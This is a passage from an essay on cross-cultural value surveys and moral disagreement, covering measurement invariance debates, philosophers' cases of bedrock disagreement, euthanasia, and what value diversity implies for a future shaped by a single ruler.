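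Researchers can correct some of these problems with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people. Suppose Ingrid in Sweden and Ngozi in Nigeria each rate themselves 4 out of 6 on tradition. Both then read about a man who prays every week but lets his children skip family ceremonies. Ingrid gives him a 5 and Ngozi gives him a 3. Since they read about the same man, a researcher can infer that Ingrid is less traditional than he is and Ngozi is more traditional. This assumes that each woman rates him by the standard she applies to herself, and that both understand the description the same way.

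Vignettes are harder to use for moral judgments. If Ingrid rates a particular divorce 9 and Ngozi rates it 3, they may be using the scale differently, or they may disagree about the divorce. We can't tell which from the vignette, because there is no fact about how justifiable the divorce is that both women should report.

They also can't help when people know what they think but say something else. A man who is certain that homosexuality is acceptable may answer 1 because his brother is in the room. Asking him again won't reveal that he misreported his view, because he will give the same answer. A Swede who disapproves may answer 8 to avoid seeming bigoted. If both kinds of misreporting are common, the surveys exaggerate the difference between the two countries.

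List experiments make it harder to tell what any one respondent thinks. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, without saying which. The others see the same four plus "homosexuality can be justified". If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 40% of people accept the fifth statement. If only 25% say so when interviewers ask directly, then perhaps 15% of people are hiding their view.

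The method estimates the size of a group but can't identify its members, except for people who agree with all five statements and so reveal that they belong to it. Its estimates are imprecise. With 600 people in each half and a standard deviation of 1 in the number of statements they choose, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question to all 1,200. The method also doesn't correct for differences in how people use a ten-point scale.

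Even without such an experiment, we can calculate how much lying it would take to produce a gap. 79% of Swedes say they accept divorce, compared with 5% of Nigerians. If 79% of Nigerians really accepted it too, 94% of those who did would have to be hiding their view. That is hard to believe about divorce, but it is easier to believe that many people hide their views on homosexuality in countries where they could go to prison for it.

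Bias that stays the same over time can affect the level of a country's answers without affecting how much they change. If fear always lowers one country's answers by 0.1, they will still rise by 0.2 when people's values rise by 0.2. But social pressure can also change. If Canadians became more embarrassed to admit that they disapprove of homosexuality, part of the increase from 0.49 to 0.74 came from a change in what they were willing to say.

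### The dispute over failed tests

Researchers disagree about whether it matters when a scale fails tests for measurement invariance. Much of the argument concerns indexes that Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel built from World Values Survey questions to measure how much people value freedom and self-expression. In a 2016 article, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested whether the survey's value indexes were comparable across countries and raised doubts about them. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, says that he and Hermann Dülmer had earlier tried to test the self-expression index, but the countries differed so much that his statistical models never reached a solution. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, argues that the later twelve-question index also relies on a faulty measurement model.

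Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, rejected the premise of such tests, arguing that an index is valid if it is related to the things it should be, whether or not its questions fit together in the same way everywhere. For example, if people score higher in countries with stronger democracies, the index probably measures something to do with wanting freedom. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complained that researchers disqualify indexes despite strong links of this kind.

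Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Invariance?*, added a mathematical argument that scales can fail simply because countries have very different averages. Suppose 5% of people in one country accept divorce and 1% accept homosexuality. Even if everyone who accepts homosexuality also accepts divorce, the correlation between the two answers can't exceed 0.44. In another country, where 79% accept divorce and 70% accept homosexuality, it can reach 0.79. The questions may appear more closely related in the second country even if people in both understand them the same way.

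Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that researchers already have methods for this problem. These methods treat each answer as a rough category on an underlying continuous scale, so they can recover a strong relationship even when most people choose the lowest option. The mathematical argument is therefore a good reason to distrust invariance tests that ignore the limits of the answer scale, but a weaker reason to stop testing for invariance.

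The two sides also disagree about what an index is. On one view, a single underlying value causes people's answers to all the questions. On the other, which Meuleman and colleagues attribute to Welzel and his co-authors, the questions together define the index, as rent and food prices define the cost of living. Approval of divorce and support for free speech then needn't rise together, just as rent and food prices needn't. But if the index is only a combination of answers, a high score doesn't show that one general value lies behind them, though it may still predict democracy very well.

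The most serious objection is that bias can itself create a link between an index and an outside measure. Suppose people in two democracies and two dictatorships value freedom equally, with an average of 5, but fear lowers the average answer in the dictatorships to 3.8. The index will separate the democracies from the dictatorships perfectly, but only because it measures fear. Meuleman and colleagues argue more generally that a link to an outside measure is good evidence only if the index is comparable across countries to begin with. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* supports this argument with two simulations and World Values Survey data on the questions about personal choice, and Sokolov had already used a simulation to show how bias can strengthen correlations between countries.

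In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) answered both critiques by restating that the standard tests can't show whether a scale is comparable when countries' averages are far apart, and that failing them doesn't make the index worse at predicting outcomes. They are right that a failed test doesn't prove that people understood the questions differently. But an index can also predict outcomes because of its bias, as in the dictatorships example. An outside measure is more convincing when fear or habits of answering couldn't have produced its link to the survey answers. For instance, we could observe whether parents who call obedience important are stricter when their children disobey.

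More recent work questions whether comparability is pass-or-fail. *The Mismeasure of Culture* traces the standards to concerns about fairness in selecting individuals, where a small bias can keep someone from being chosen, and argues that they rarely suit research on cultures. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, disputes the claim by Leitgöb and colleagues (2023) that measurement invariance "simply guarantees" comparability, arguing that statistics in the social sciences provide probabilities rather than guarantees. Researchers can also estimate how much a particular comparison would change if they let a suspect intercept differ between countries. This is more useful than a verdict on the whole scale, because a bias that would badly distort one comparison may hardly affect another.

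### Differences large enough to survive the dispute

A bias of 1.2 points would explain most of a two-point gap, but it would leave 3.9 points of the 5.1-point gap between Pakistan and the Netherlands on personal and sexual behaviour. To explain that whole gap, the bias would have to be more than four times as large and affect the average of seven questions. People who trust invariance tests and people who trust outside links can both accept that the Dutch are more permissive than Pakistanis about such behaviour, though they may disagree about how much more.

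They can also accept that the two populations have moved apart on at least some questions. The pattern appears in both ratings and choices from a list, and when the same countries are compared over time. The size of the increase is less certain. If nearly everyone in 1981 gave homosexuality the lowest possible rating, the scale could not separate mild from strong disapproval, and part of the later divergence could have existed already.

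Three sets of surveys show broad agreement across countries about values such as caring for others. This finding doesn't depend on whether people in one country give slightly higher ratings than people in another, because it rests only on which values people in each country rate above the rest. A bad translation could change the position of one value, but it would take many separate mistakes to make people in more than fifty countries appear to put kindness above power if they didn't.

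Small differences between countries are much less reliable. If two countries average 5.0 and 5.4 on a scale, a slightly different translation could reverse their order. A strong correlation between the scale and democracy across all countries wouldn't show that these two are in the right order. An index can therefore be useful for studying the world as a whole but unreliable for judging whether Belgians value freedom more than Austrians.

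## Which disagreements would survive reflection

Even if Pakistanis and Dutch people really hold different values about sex and family life today, they might agree if they learned the same facts, lived in similar conditions and thought carefully. Philosophers have argued about how often this would happen because it matters for moral realism, the view that moral questions have objective answers. Many realists expect good reasoning to bring people to agree, while their critics look for disagreements that it wouldn't settle. The critics' cases are also useful for interpreting surveys, since each is an attempt to explain a difference in moral judgment.

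### Why people disagree

Marta and Devi disagree about whether adult children must take a frail parent into their home. Marta says they must, and Devi says they needn't. There are several possible reasons:

- **Factual beliefs.** Marta thinks that people die sooner in nursing homes, and Devi thinks they don't.
- **Circumstances.** Devi's town has good nursing homes and Marta's has none. They may both believe that parents should get good care, and both be right about their own town.
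- **Self-interest or group loyalty.** Devi would have to give up her job to look after her mother, or Marta's community prides itself on never using nursing homes.
- **Errors of reasoning.** Marta thinks the duty falls on daughters and not on sons, but can't name any difference between them that would justify this.

A bedrock disagreement is a moral disagreement that would remain even if both people knew the same facts, had the same circumstances in mind, had nothing at stake and reasoned well. Under those conditions, Marta might still think that children owe their parents their own time and not just good care, and Devi might still disagree. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, calls this kind of disagreement "fundamental". He notes that people who merely apply one principle in different circumstances don't really disagree.

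Nobody has put two populations into these ideal conditions, so philosophers take an actual disagreement and check whether any of the ordinary explanations fits.

### The Hopi and the birds

Richard Brandt, who later proposed cognitive psychotherapy as an idealising procedure, did some of this checking himself. According to Doris and Stich's *As a Matter of Fact* (2005), he found the anthropology of his day unhelpful because it rarely showed how much of a moral disagreement came from beliefs about religion or the universe. He therefore studied the Hopi people of the American Southwest himself and published the results in 1954.

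Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived long. One man told Brandt that the birds sometimes got tired and died, and that "Nobody objects to this". Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why the Hopi didn't object when many white Americans did. But the Hopi didn't think animals were insensitive to pain, or were rewarded in an afterlife for their suffering. They seemed to consider animals closer to humans than most white Americans did. Brandt concluded that there was a "basic difference of attitude", although he warned that ethnography seldom allows much confidence about this.

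Brandt's interviews make the most obvious factual explanations of the difference unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that it would survive reflection. People may fail to object to a practice only because they have never thought about it. A Hopi mother might have changed her mind if someone had asked her to compare the bird with a dog. A white American who was shocked by how the birds were treated might have found it hard to defend hunting for sport.

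In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams questioned whether Brandt could know that the two groups were even judging the same thing. She argues that practices and statements get their meaning from the culture around them. An outsider may see cruelty where the Hopi saw something else, much as one parent sees bullying where another sees teasing. Moody-Adams thinks this creates an "insuperable" difficulty for anyone who claims to have found an unresolvable disagreement. *Review of Familiar Places* (Feleppa, 2000) describes her as defending "a cautious optimism" that moral philosophy can help with everyday moral questions.

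The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* replies to Moody-Adams that careful observation and interviews can tell us a lot about what people mean, and that if they couldn't, they couldn't show that cultures agree either. That seems right, but the asymmetry in her objection is still real. To show that a disagreement is fundamental, a researcher has to rule out every other explanation, and one overlooked belief can undo the argument.

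### Insults in the American South

Misunderstanding is less likely when both groups speak the same language and live in the same country. Doris and Stich therefore turned to research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who argued in 1996 that many white people in the American South still belong to a culture of honour. In such a culture, a man must respond to an insult, with violence if necessary, or other people will think they can bully him. Nisbett and Cohen traced this culture to settlers from remote parts of Britain. These settlers had herded animals, which are easy to steal, in places where no authority could stop thieves.

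Researchers sent letters to hundreds of employers from an invented job applicant who admitted to a past crime. In some letters, he had killed a man who boasted in a bar about sleeping with his fiancée and then challenged him to a fight. In others, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Judging by the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, whose crime one southerner called "just an unfortunate incident", but they were not more sympathetic to the thief.

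In a laboratory experiment, a stranger bumped into male students and swore at them. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, then rose by about 85% in southerners and 35% in northerners. Without the insult, they rose by about 40% in both groups.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that none of the usual explanations fits this case. Northerners and southerners agree that the man in the bar was insulting. Southerners don't profit from being quick to fight, and the employers sympathized with a stranger from Michigan. There is also no independent evidence that southerners reason badly.

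Fitzpatrick reports that Brian Leiter, Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser have questioned whether southerners and northerners disagree about when violence is permissible. Southerners might just be more willing to forgive it or less strongly opposed to it. The letters fit this reading, because an employer can wish a man luck without approving of what he did. Nisbett and Cohen's surveys are better evidence of a moral disagreement. White southerners were more likely to call violence "extremely justified" after various affronts, and to say that someone who didn't respond violently was "not much of a man".

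The cortisol results show how strongly southern students reacted to insults, but not whether they approved of their reaction. Like Harriet, who wished she didn't want her co-worker to fail, a student might wish that insults bothered him less. Doris and Stich also accept that some southerners might change their minds if they became vividly aware of how many deaths the code causes, though others might still prefer death to dishonour. They place the burden of proof on those who predict a change of mind. But without a study in which southerners discuss the code and its harms at length, there is little reason to favour either prediction.

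*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* disputes Nisbett and Cohen's herding explanation and describes honour as a system for regulating competition over prestige. On this account, honour norms differ from liberal ones even more deeply than their theory implies. But the paper also finds honour norms morally plausible in some contexts, and concludes that there may be more than one sound set of values. If so, northerners and southerners could both reflect well and still disagree.

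### The magistrate and the mob

In another of Doris and Plakias's cases, two things that most people care about conflict. In an unpublished study by Kaiping Peng and colleagues, Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish someone at once, there will be riots and many people will die. The authorities don't know who did it, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say this was wrong, and the Chinese students tended to say it was right.

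The researchers also asked factual questions, such as whether the innocent man would suffer and whether riots would cause suffering, and the groups' answers did not differ significantly. The town was imaginary, so none of the students had anything to gain. Doris and Plakias therefore thought the disagreement would probably persist even with better information and reasoning.

This is less secure than it looks. The students may have assumed different things about what the story left open, such as whether people would eventually discover the fraud. Robson (2022), in *Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement*, argues that people in such cases show partiality and other defects that ideal judges would lack. A student with no personal stake in the town can still identify with its majority or its minorities. Answering the question also requires a trade-off, the kind of judgment that changes most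 easily with how researchers ask.

Fitzpatrick points out that the Chinese students tended to hold the townspeople responsible for the innocent man's punishment, which suggests they thought he had been wronged. Both groups seem to have valued individual liberty and community peace but weighted them differently. C. D. Meyers argued in 2013 that people on opposite sides of such cases agree about moral values, but *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) rejects this way of explaining away the disagreement.

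People who share all the same values may still disagree about what to do because they weigh those values differently. For example, two people might both care about an innocent man and the potential victims of a riot, but one would never frame the man, while the other would do it to save ten lives. If they still weighed these concerns differently after reflection, their disagreement would be fundamental.

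### Actions and omissions in Chiapas

Fraser and Hauser prefer a case in which people seem to use different principles. Linda Abarbanell and Hauser studied moral judgments in a rural Mayan community in Chiapas, Mexico. People there did not judge harmful actions to be worse than failures to act that caused the same harm. Mayan people in a nearby city did, as did Western internet users. For example, the city-dwellers and internet users would think it worse to push someone into a river than to watch him drown when they could easily save him.

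The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a compelling example of systematic cultural difference. It also cites a 2016 study of ten societies by H. Clark Barrett and colleagues. Whether an act was intentional greatly affected how people judged it in some of these societies, including both Western ones, but made little or no difference in others.

Of the philosophers' cases, these studies are the best evidence that people's principles differ, because they compare judgments of acts and omissions, or of intended and unintended acts, within each society. Someone who rates everything harshly would rate both harshly, so the comparison removes much of the effect of people using scales differently. However, the contrast between village and city suggests that the principle may depend on how people live. In a village where everyone relies on their neighbours, failing to help may seem as hostile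 as causing harm.

It also isn't obvious which group would change its mind after reflection. Consequentialists, who were about as numerous as deontologists in the PhilPapers survey, agree with the villagers that the distinction between acts and omissions doesn't matter in itself. Long reflection could therefore move some internet users towards the villagers' view, or divide both groups.

Philosophers chose all these cases because people disagree about them, so the cases are weak evidence of how common bedrock disagreement is. Fitzpatrick cites work by John Mikhail on striking similarities between cultures in judgments about battery. Sauer (2019) goes further in *The Argument from Agreement* and says that there isn't much moral disagreement overall.

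### Shared values with different applications

In a study by Hanel and colleagues, participants in Brazil, India and Britain thought of different examples of the same values. This could happen for three reasons, only one of which would make a disagreement fundamental.

Circumstances can lead people to apply the same value differently. A woman who values security might think of door locks if burglary is common in her city, while another who lives where burglary is rare might think of a pension. If they swapped cities, each would probably think of the other's example.

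Maio and colleagues' experiments on equality suggested that people can also fail to notice that a value applies. They may accept that it does as soon as a friend points this out.

Finally, people may disagree about how far a value extends, as Turks and other Europeans seem to do with equality. Suppose Emre thinks husbands and wives deserve equal respect but should have different duties, while Anna thinks assigning duties by sex is itself unequal. Pointing out that women are people won't settle this, because Emre already agrees. He may think children suffer when both parents work, and if so, evidence about children might change his mind. If it doesn't, he and Anna may disagree fundamentally, even though both say they value equality.

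To find out whether a disagreement about a particular practice is fundamental, researchers therefore have to ask why people apply a value as they do.

### Euthanasia, step by step

Euthanasia is a good test case because it is one of the World Values Survey items on which countries have moved furthest apart. Suppose 69% of people in country A and 24% in country B say it is justifiable. A 45-point gap like this seems to show a conflict of ideals.

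Some respondents would answer differently if asked again. If 13.3% of answers in both countries are random mistakes, the real gap is about 61 points (45 ÷ 0.734) rather than the measured 45. Researchers have good data on instability, but mostly from other questions, so we can only use judgment in assuming that answers about euthanasia are as steady as, say, those about abortion.

Some disagreement about euthanasia may come from the wording of the survey question, which doesn't say whether the patient has asked to die. A man in country A may picture a woman with cancer who has begged for a lethal injection for months, while a man in country B may picture a hospital getting rid of a patient who can't pay. The two men might well agree about both patients. The standard question can't show how often this happens, but researchers could check by describing the same patient to everyone. Framing experiments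 on other subjects give only a rough idea of how much the answers might change.

**Comparability.** We can't test a single question for measurement invariance, so here too we have to rely on judgment. Translation is an obvious worry. German speakers usually say "Sterbehilfe" (roughly "help with dying") because the Nazis used "Euthanasie" for the murder of disabled people. An interviewer who used "Euthanasie" would probably get different answers. Still, if 69% of people in country B really accepted euthanasia too, about two-thirds of them would have to be misunderstanding the question or hiding their view.

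**Factual beliefs.** People may disagree about whether doctors can control pain at the end of life, how often they misjudge how long a patient will live, or whether legal euthanasia puts pressure on disabled people. Researchers would have to run the same deliberative poll on euthanasia in both countries to learn how much of the gap comes from these beliefs. Without such a poll, any figure is a guess. New information could move people in either direction.

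People who share a value may disagree about euthanasia because their circumstances differ. In country A, a dying patient may have a free hospice bed and a doctor she has known for years. In country B, her children may have to sell their house to pay for her care. People in both countries could believe that nobody should die to save money, yet conclude that euthanasia is safe in country A and dangerous in country B. To hold circumstances constant, researchers could ask everyone to judge a patient in country A's health system. Surveys can also measure the quality of care and trust in doctors, but how much of the difference between the countries' answers these factors explain is again a matter of judgment.

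Some people oppose euthanasia because their party or church does, and some may support it because they dread having to nurse a relative. Others accept switching off a ventilator but reject a lethal injection. This need not be a mistake, since they may believe that killing is worse than letting someone die. The villagers in Chiapas might see no difference between the two, so people could still hold opposite views about the injection after correcting their mistakes.

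Even after reflection, some people will probably still think that a dying person may choose when to die, and others that nobody may deliberately end an innocent life. No survey measures how many people would remain on each side. Many of those who object do so for religious reasons, which creates the hardest problem in working out which disagreements would survive reflection.

### Is belief in God a factual belief?

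Grace, who lives in country B, opposes euthanasia because she believes that only God may end a life. Lars, in country A, doesn't believe in God and thinks the choice belongs to the patient.

Grace and Lars arguably disagree about a fact, since whether there is a God who forbids euthanasia doesn't depend on what either of them wants. Brandt reasoned this way about the Hopi when he asked whether they expected animals to be rewarded after death. If they had, a factual belief would have explained their attitude. Doris and Stich likewise count religious and cosmological views as nonmoral beliefs.

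But trusting God may be part of what Grace thinks a good life is, not just a belief that affects her views on medicine, and it may guide how she weighs evidence and whom she believes. If an idealising procedure required her to set her faith aside, she could reasonably say that the conclusion was no longer hers. The facts are also hard to separate from the values. Doris and Stich acknowledge a similar difficulty with words like "insult", which both describe an act and judge it, and "sacred" is at least as difficult.

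Researchers could make some progress by asking people what they would think if they changed their minds about God. They could ask Grace whether she would still object to euthanasia if she became convinced that God leaves the decision to the patient. If she says no, her objection depends on a factual belief. If she says yes, because people shouldn't dispose of a life, she has an ideal that doesn't depend on that belief. They could also ask Lars whether he would consider euthanasia wrong if he became convinced that God exists and forbids it. If he says that patients should still decide for themselves, he and Grace disagree about God's authority as well as God's existence. People may predict their own reactions badly, and Grace may refuse to answer, but asking is better than classifying all religious beliefs the same way in advance.

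The choice can make a large difference to the estimate. Suppose that 20% of people in country A and 80% in country B share Grace's belief that only God may end a life. Among those who share it, 25% in country A and 15% in country B nonetheless say that euthanasia is justifiable. Among everyone else, 80% and 60% do. These figures produce the original totals of 69% and 24%. If reflection settled the religious question one way or the other, the totals would change as follows:

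| | Country A accepts euthanasia | Country B accepts euthanasia | Gap | Chance that one random person from each country disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious beliefs stay as they are | 69% | 24% | 45 points | 60% |
| Everyone rejects Grace's belief | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 44% |
| Everyone accepts Grace's belief | 25% | 15% | 10 points | 33% |

If religious belief is part of people's ideals, the whole 45-point gap could survive reflection. If it is a factual belief, at most 20 or 10 points could, depending on who is right about God. These figures are upper limits unless reflection creates new disagreements, because some of the remaining gap may come from circumstances or other factual beliefs.

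The last column changes less than the gap because people also disagree with their compatriots. Even if everyone agreed about God, between a third and just under half of the pairs would disagree about euthanasia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology* suggests that agreement under ideal conditions should leave only "minimal dissent", and disagreement in a third of pairs is more than that.

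The calculation assumes that people who changed their religious beliefs would judge euthanasia the way people in their country who already hold those beliefs do. But someone who loses her faith at fifty may keep the moral convictions she grew up with. In that case, the gap would shrink less than calculated, and what looked like a consequence of religion would be an ideal that can survive without it.

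Another possibility, perhaps the most realistic, is that God's existence is a factual question that no amount of reflection would settle. Philosophers who have spent their careers on the arguments about God still disagree. If Grace and Lars did too, their disagreement about euthanasia wouldn't be bedrock in the strict sense, since one of them would be wrong about a fact. But it would survive any reflection they could actually carry out, and they would still want different laws.

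## What survey diversity implies for a future shaped by one actor

Grace and Lars want different laws on euthanasia, but neither is likely to write the law alone. In a one-actor future, a single person or group would settle such questions for everyone, perhaps permanently. The survey gaps between countries are a poor measure of what everyone else would lose, partly because surveys cover so few of the choices this actor would face, and partly because the actor wouldn't be a typical respondent.

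### A small island

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill ask whether people will manage to create a future close to the best one possible. Applied to a single ruler, their argument has four steps:

1. Only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value that is possible.
2. Nobody is likely to hit such a narrow target without aiming at it.
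3. So we could expect a single ruler to succeed only if reflection would lead most people to the same accurate view of what is good, and make them want to act on it.
4. It probably wouldn't.

They compare a great future to a small, distant island that a ship is unlikely to reach unless somebody steers for it. An unusual ruler might achieve such a future even if most people wouldn't, but we couldn't count on getting that ruler.

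The first step depends on the best uses of resources being far better than typical ones. According to a footnote in the essay, the vast majority of possible experiences have less than half the value of the best ones that the same resources could produce. If so, a ruler could fill the galaxy with pleasant lives and still miss most of the value that was possible. Someone who thinks that a few billion healthy, free people living in peace is about as good as things can get will reject this step, and will think that many possible futures are close to the best.

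Moorhouse and MacAskill support the last step with a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that a ruler who learned them wouldn't care, or would avoid learning them, much as people avoid lectures on how much they should give to charity. If there are no such truths, nothing beyond people's own starting points leads them to the same answer. Even two people who decide that only happiness matters would have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of brain or computer produce the most of it for the resources used.

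### The case for trusting a ruler

Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a dictator would have a good chance of getting it right. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because much moral disagreement comes from factual errors or from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. A ruler advised by a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, could correct both. He could also have it simulate his reflection from many starting points and in many orders. Boris could read his two essays in only one order, but this ruler could see where each order led and ask why the results differed.

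The ruler would also be extraordinarily rich. Suppose that each unit of wealth he spends on doing good is always worth 1 to him, while the value of spending on himself falls as he spends more, so that the tenth unit is worth 10, the hundredth is worth 1 and the thousandth is worth 0.1. If he has 50 units, he spends them all on himself, but if he has a million, he spends about 100 on himself and the other 99.99% on doing good. Even a weak wish to do good could therefore determine how he uses nearly all his wealth.

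Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this argument has some force, but doubt that selfish wishes always run out. A ruler might want to collect galaxies, or to have ever more shrines to himself. They also estimate that the world's billionaires could draw about $800 billion a year from their wealth without reducing it, and that they actually give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that amount. This is weak evidence about a ruler, since many billionaires reinvest their money and could give it away later. But even a ruler who stops spending on himself may spend the rest on a mistaken ideology.

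The argument from good advice has a similar gap, because the ruler chooses the adviser and the questions. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their goals, not whether to change them. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who suspects that, after countless years of reflection, she would no longer see why her partner deserved special treatment. She would probably still buy her partner a birthday present. The people who corrected their own contradictions in experiments did so because a researcher pointed them out and asked about them, but a ruler could dismiss the researcher.

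### How much present agreement tells us

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this agreement is weak evidence that their ideals would converge, because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only getting what one wants matters will both vote for hospitals. Once everybody is healthy, the first might want to turn people into beings who feel constant bliss and hardly want anything, which the second might consider a disaster.

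Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* quotes the writer Scott Alexander on the same pattern. Alexander says moral theories agree about stealing from the poor because people built the theories to fit such cases. He jokes that, taken to extremes, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality would have everyone singing songs of praise in giant cubes made of semiprecious stones.

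This objection works well for health and money but less well for kindness. People nearly everywhere rank caring for those close to them above power, and most of them probably don't value their children's welfare as a means to something else. But people who agree on this can still disagree about how much they owe to strangers, or to beings that don't yet exist.

People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon church had long endorsed polygamy when the American government began pressing it to stop. In 1890, the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Agreement reached this way may not last once the pressure stops. But conformity can also exaggerate disagreement between countries, if people in each adjust their answers to suit their neighbours.

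Moral progress is another possible reason for optimism, since most countries have abolished slavery and even dictators now claim to be democrats. But people judge that progress by modern values. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to friends spread along a beach at sunset, who each see the line of light on the water pointing straight at them, an image they borrow from Douglas Hofstadter. The shift towards liberal values may also have come from industrial economies, trade or the outcome of wars, and advanced AI could remove some of those causes. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* likewise concludes that a historical trend towards agreement isn't enough to defend moral realism, and that anyone who appeals to such a trend needs a genuine history of morality. It's also unclear whether the trend exists. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention Jackson and Medvedev's finding that countries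 have moved apart, though they say they haven't checked it.

### Does reflection scatter people or gather them?

Their last reason for discounting present agreement is that people have hardly begun to reflect. Two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, whichever directions they take, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

Another footnote models the comparison by having each person's views drift at random, independently of everyone else's. The expected distance between two people then grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection puts them ten times as far apart. This is much slower than the image of the walkers suggests. After a hundred miles, two people walking in straight lines would be about 16,000 times as far apart as they were after ten metres, compared with about 127 times if they wandered at random.

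However, reflection that corrects errors can bring people closer together, unlike a random walk. Suppose Alma and Ben start 20 points apart on a moral question, and each year of reflection moves each of them about one point in a random direction. After a century, the typical gap between them is about 24 points. If each also closes a tenth of the distance to the correct answer every year, the effect of their original disagreement fades and the typical gap settles at about 3 points. But if Alma is drawn to one answer and Ben to another 20 points away, they will stay about 20 points apart.

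So the random walk illustrates what would happen if nothing pulled people together, but it isn't evidence that nothing does. Facts pull people towards the same answer, at least when people can check them. It is harder to say whether anything does so once people agree on the facts. Human nature might, since people have similar bodies, needs and childhoods. Carlsmith calls the idea that humans would reliably converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He points out that many people who assume this about humans worry that an AI reflecting on its values could end up almost anywhere, and asks why human reflection should be so much more predictable.

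Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that humans would converge with one another but not with AIs or aliens. They think human nature is too vague to settle exactly which experiences are best, and that an argument strong enough to settle this for all humans would probably persuade other thinking beings too. That seems right for very precise questions, but human nature may be enough to settle cruder ones, such as whether parents should care about their children.

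The evidence on reflection is similarly mixed. Americans who deliberated together moved closer on policies, and philosophers agree more about abortion than about moral theory, so reflection seems to produce more agreement on particular decisions than on general aims. But even a philosopher's whole career involves much less reflection than Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind.

### Questions that surveys don't ask

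When people's answers depend on factual errors or local circumstances, as some answers about euthanasia probably do, surveys overstate how much their ideals differ. A ruler who gave every dying patient a hospice bed and a trusted doctor might reduce disagreement about euthanasia without changing anyone's ideals.

Surveys understate how much people's ideals differ when they leave out the questions on which those ideals differ most. The World Values Survey's 19 actions and Schwartz's 21 portraits do not cover how many people there should be, how to treat digital minds (computer programs that have experiences, if such programs are possible), or which experiences are most worth having.

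Population size is a good example. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. Total utilitarians, who think a world is better the more wellbeing it contains in total, may see the absence of those people as an enormous loss. Most parents who stopped at two children don't think they did anything wrong. Two women could give family the highest possible score in a survey, agree about divorce and abortion, and still disagree about whether it matters that hundreds of millions of people never existed.

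Digital minds harmed by a mistake might never complain, because their designers could make them enjoy serving. Many past reforms began with protests by the people who were suffering, but this can't happen when the victims are content or, like chickens on a factory farm, can't organise.

People also differ over whether the future should stay human. Moorhouse, answering questions about the essay in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, contrasts people who want a future with recognisably human values with people who would welcome very different successors. At present, both groups want to prevent an AI catastrophe, so their disagreement has little effect.

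Adding questions about digital minds to the World Values Survey wouldn't help much. Most people have never thought about the subject, so they would answer with whatever came to mind, and many would give a different answer a few months later. We would learn that their opinions were unsettled, but not what they would think after reflection.

### Agreeing on six questions

Suppose the best future depends on six questions: how many people should exist, whether digital minds count, which experiences are best, how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering, whether nature matters apart from its effects on anyone, and how important equality is. Two people reflect carefully on all six. If they have a 70% chance of agreeing on each question, and the questions are independent, their chance of agreeing on all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If the chance on each question is 95%, the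 chance of complete agreement rises to 74%. For an even chance of complete agreement, they would need about an 89% chance of agreeing on each question.

The probabilities are invented, and people's answers are probably not independent, since someone who thinks that only experiences matter will tend to answer several of the questions accordingly. Suppose that half of all pairs share a general outlook and agree on each question with probability 0.95, while the other half do so with probability 0.45. The average is still 0.7, but the chance that a random pair agree on everything rises to 37%. If any pair who agreed on one question always agreed on the rest, it would be 70%.

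Complete agreement may not be necessary, either. The table shows the average share of the possible value that one person gets, by her own standards, if the other decides everything.

| What each disagreement costs | 70% agreement, independent | 70% agreement, half of pairs share an outlook | 95% agreement, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12% | 37% | 74% |
| Half of the value that is left | 38% | 50% | 86% |
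| One-sixth of the total | 70% | 70% | 95% |

Anyone who thinks a great future is a very narrow target will expect something close to the top row. The prospects are much better if agreement has diminishing returns, so that any four shared answers bring nearly all the value. With 70% agreement on each question, two people have a 74% chance of agreeing on at least four.

But the table leaves out results that are worse than nothing. If the ruler creates billions of digital servants who suffer because he doesn't think they count, agreement on the other five questions may not make up for their suffering.

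Moorhouse says in the thread that a future with a tiny fraction of the greatest possible value could still be wildly better than the present. For someone deciding whether to fear a future shaped by one actor, the comparison with the present may matter more than the distance from the best possible future.

### From a population to a ruler

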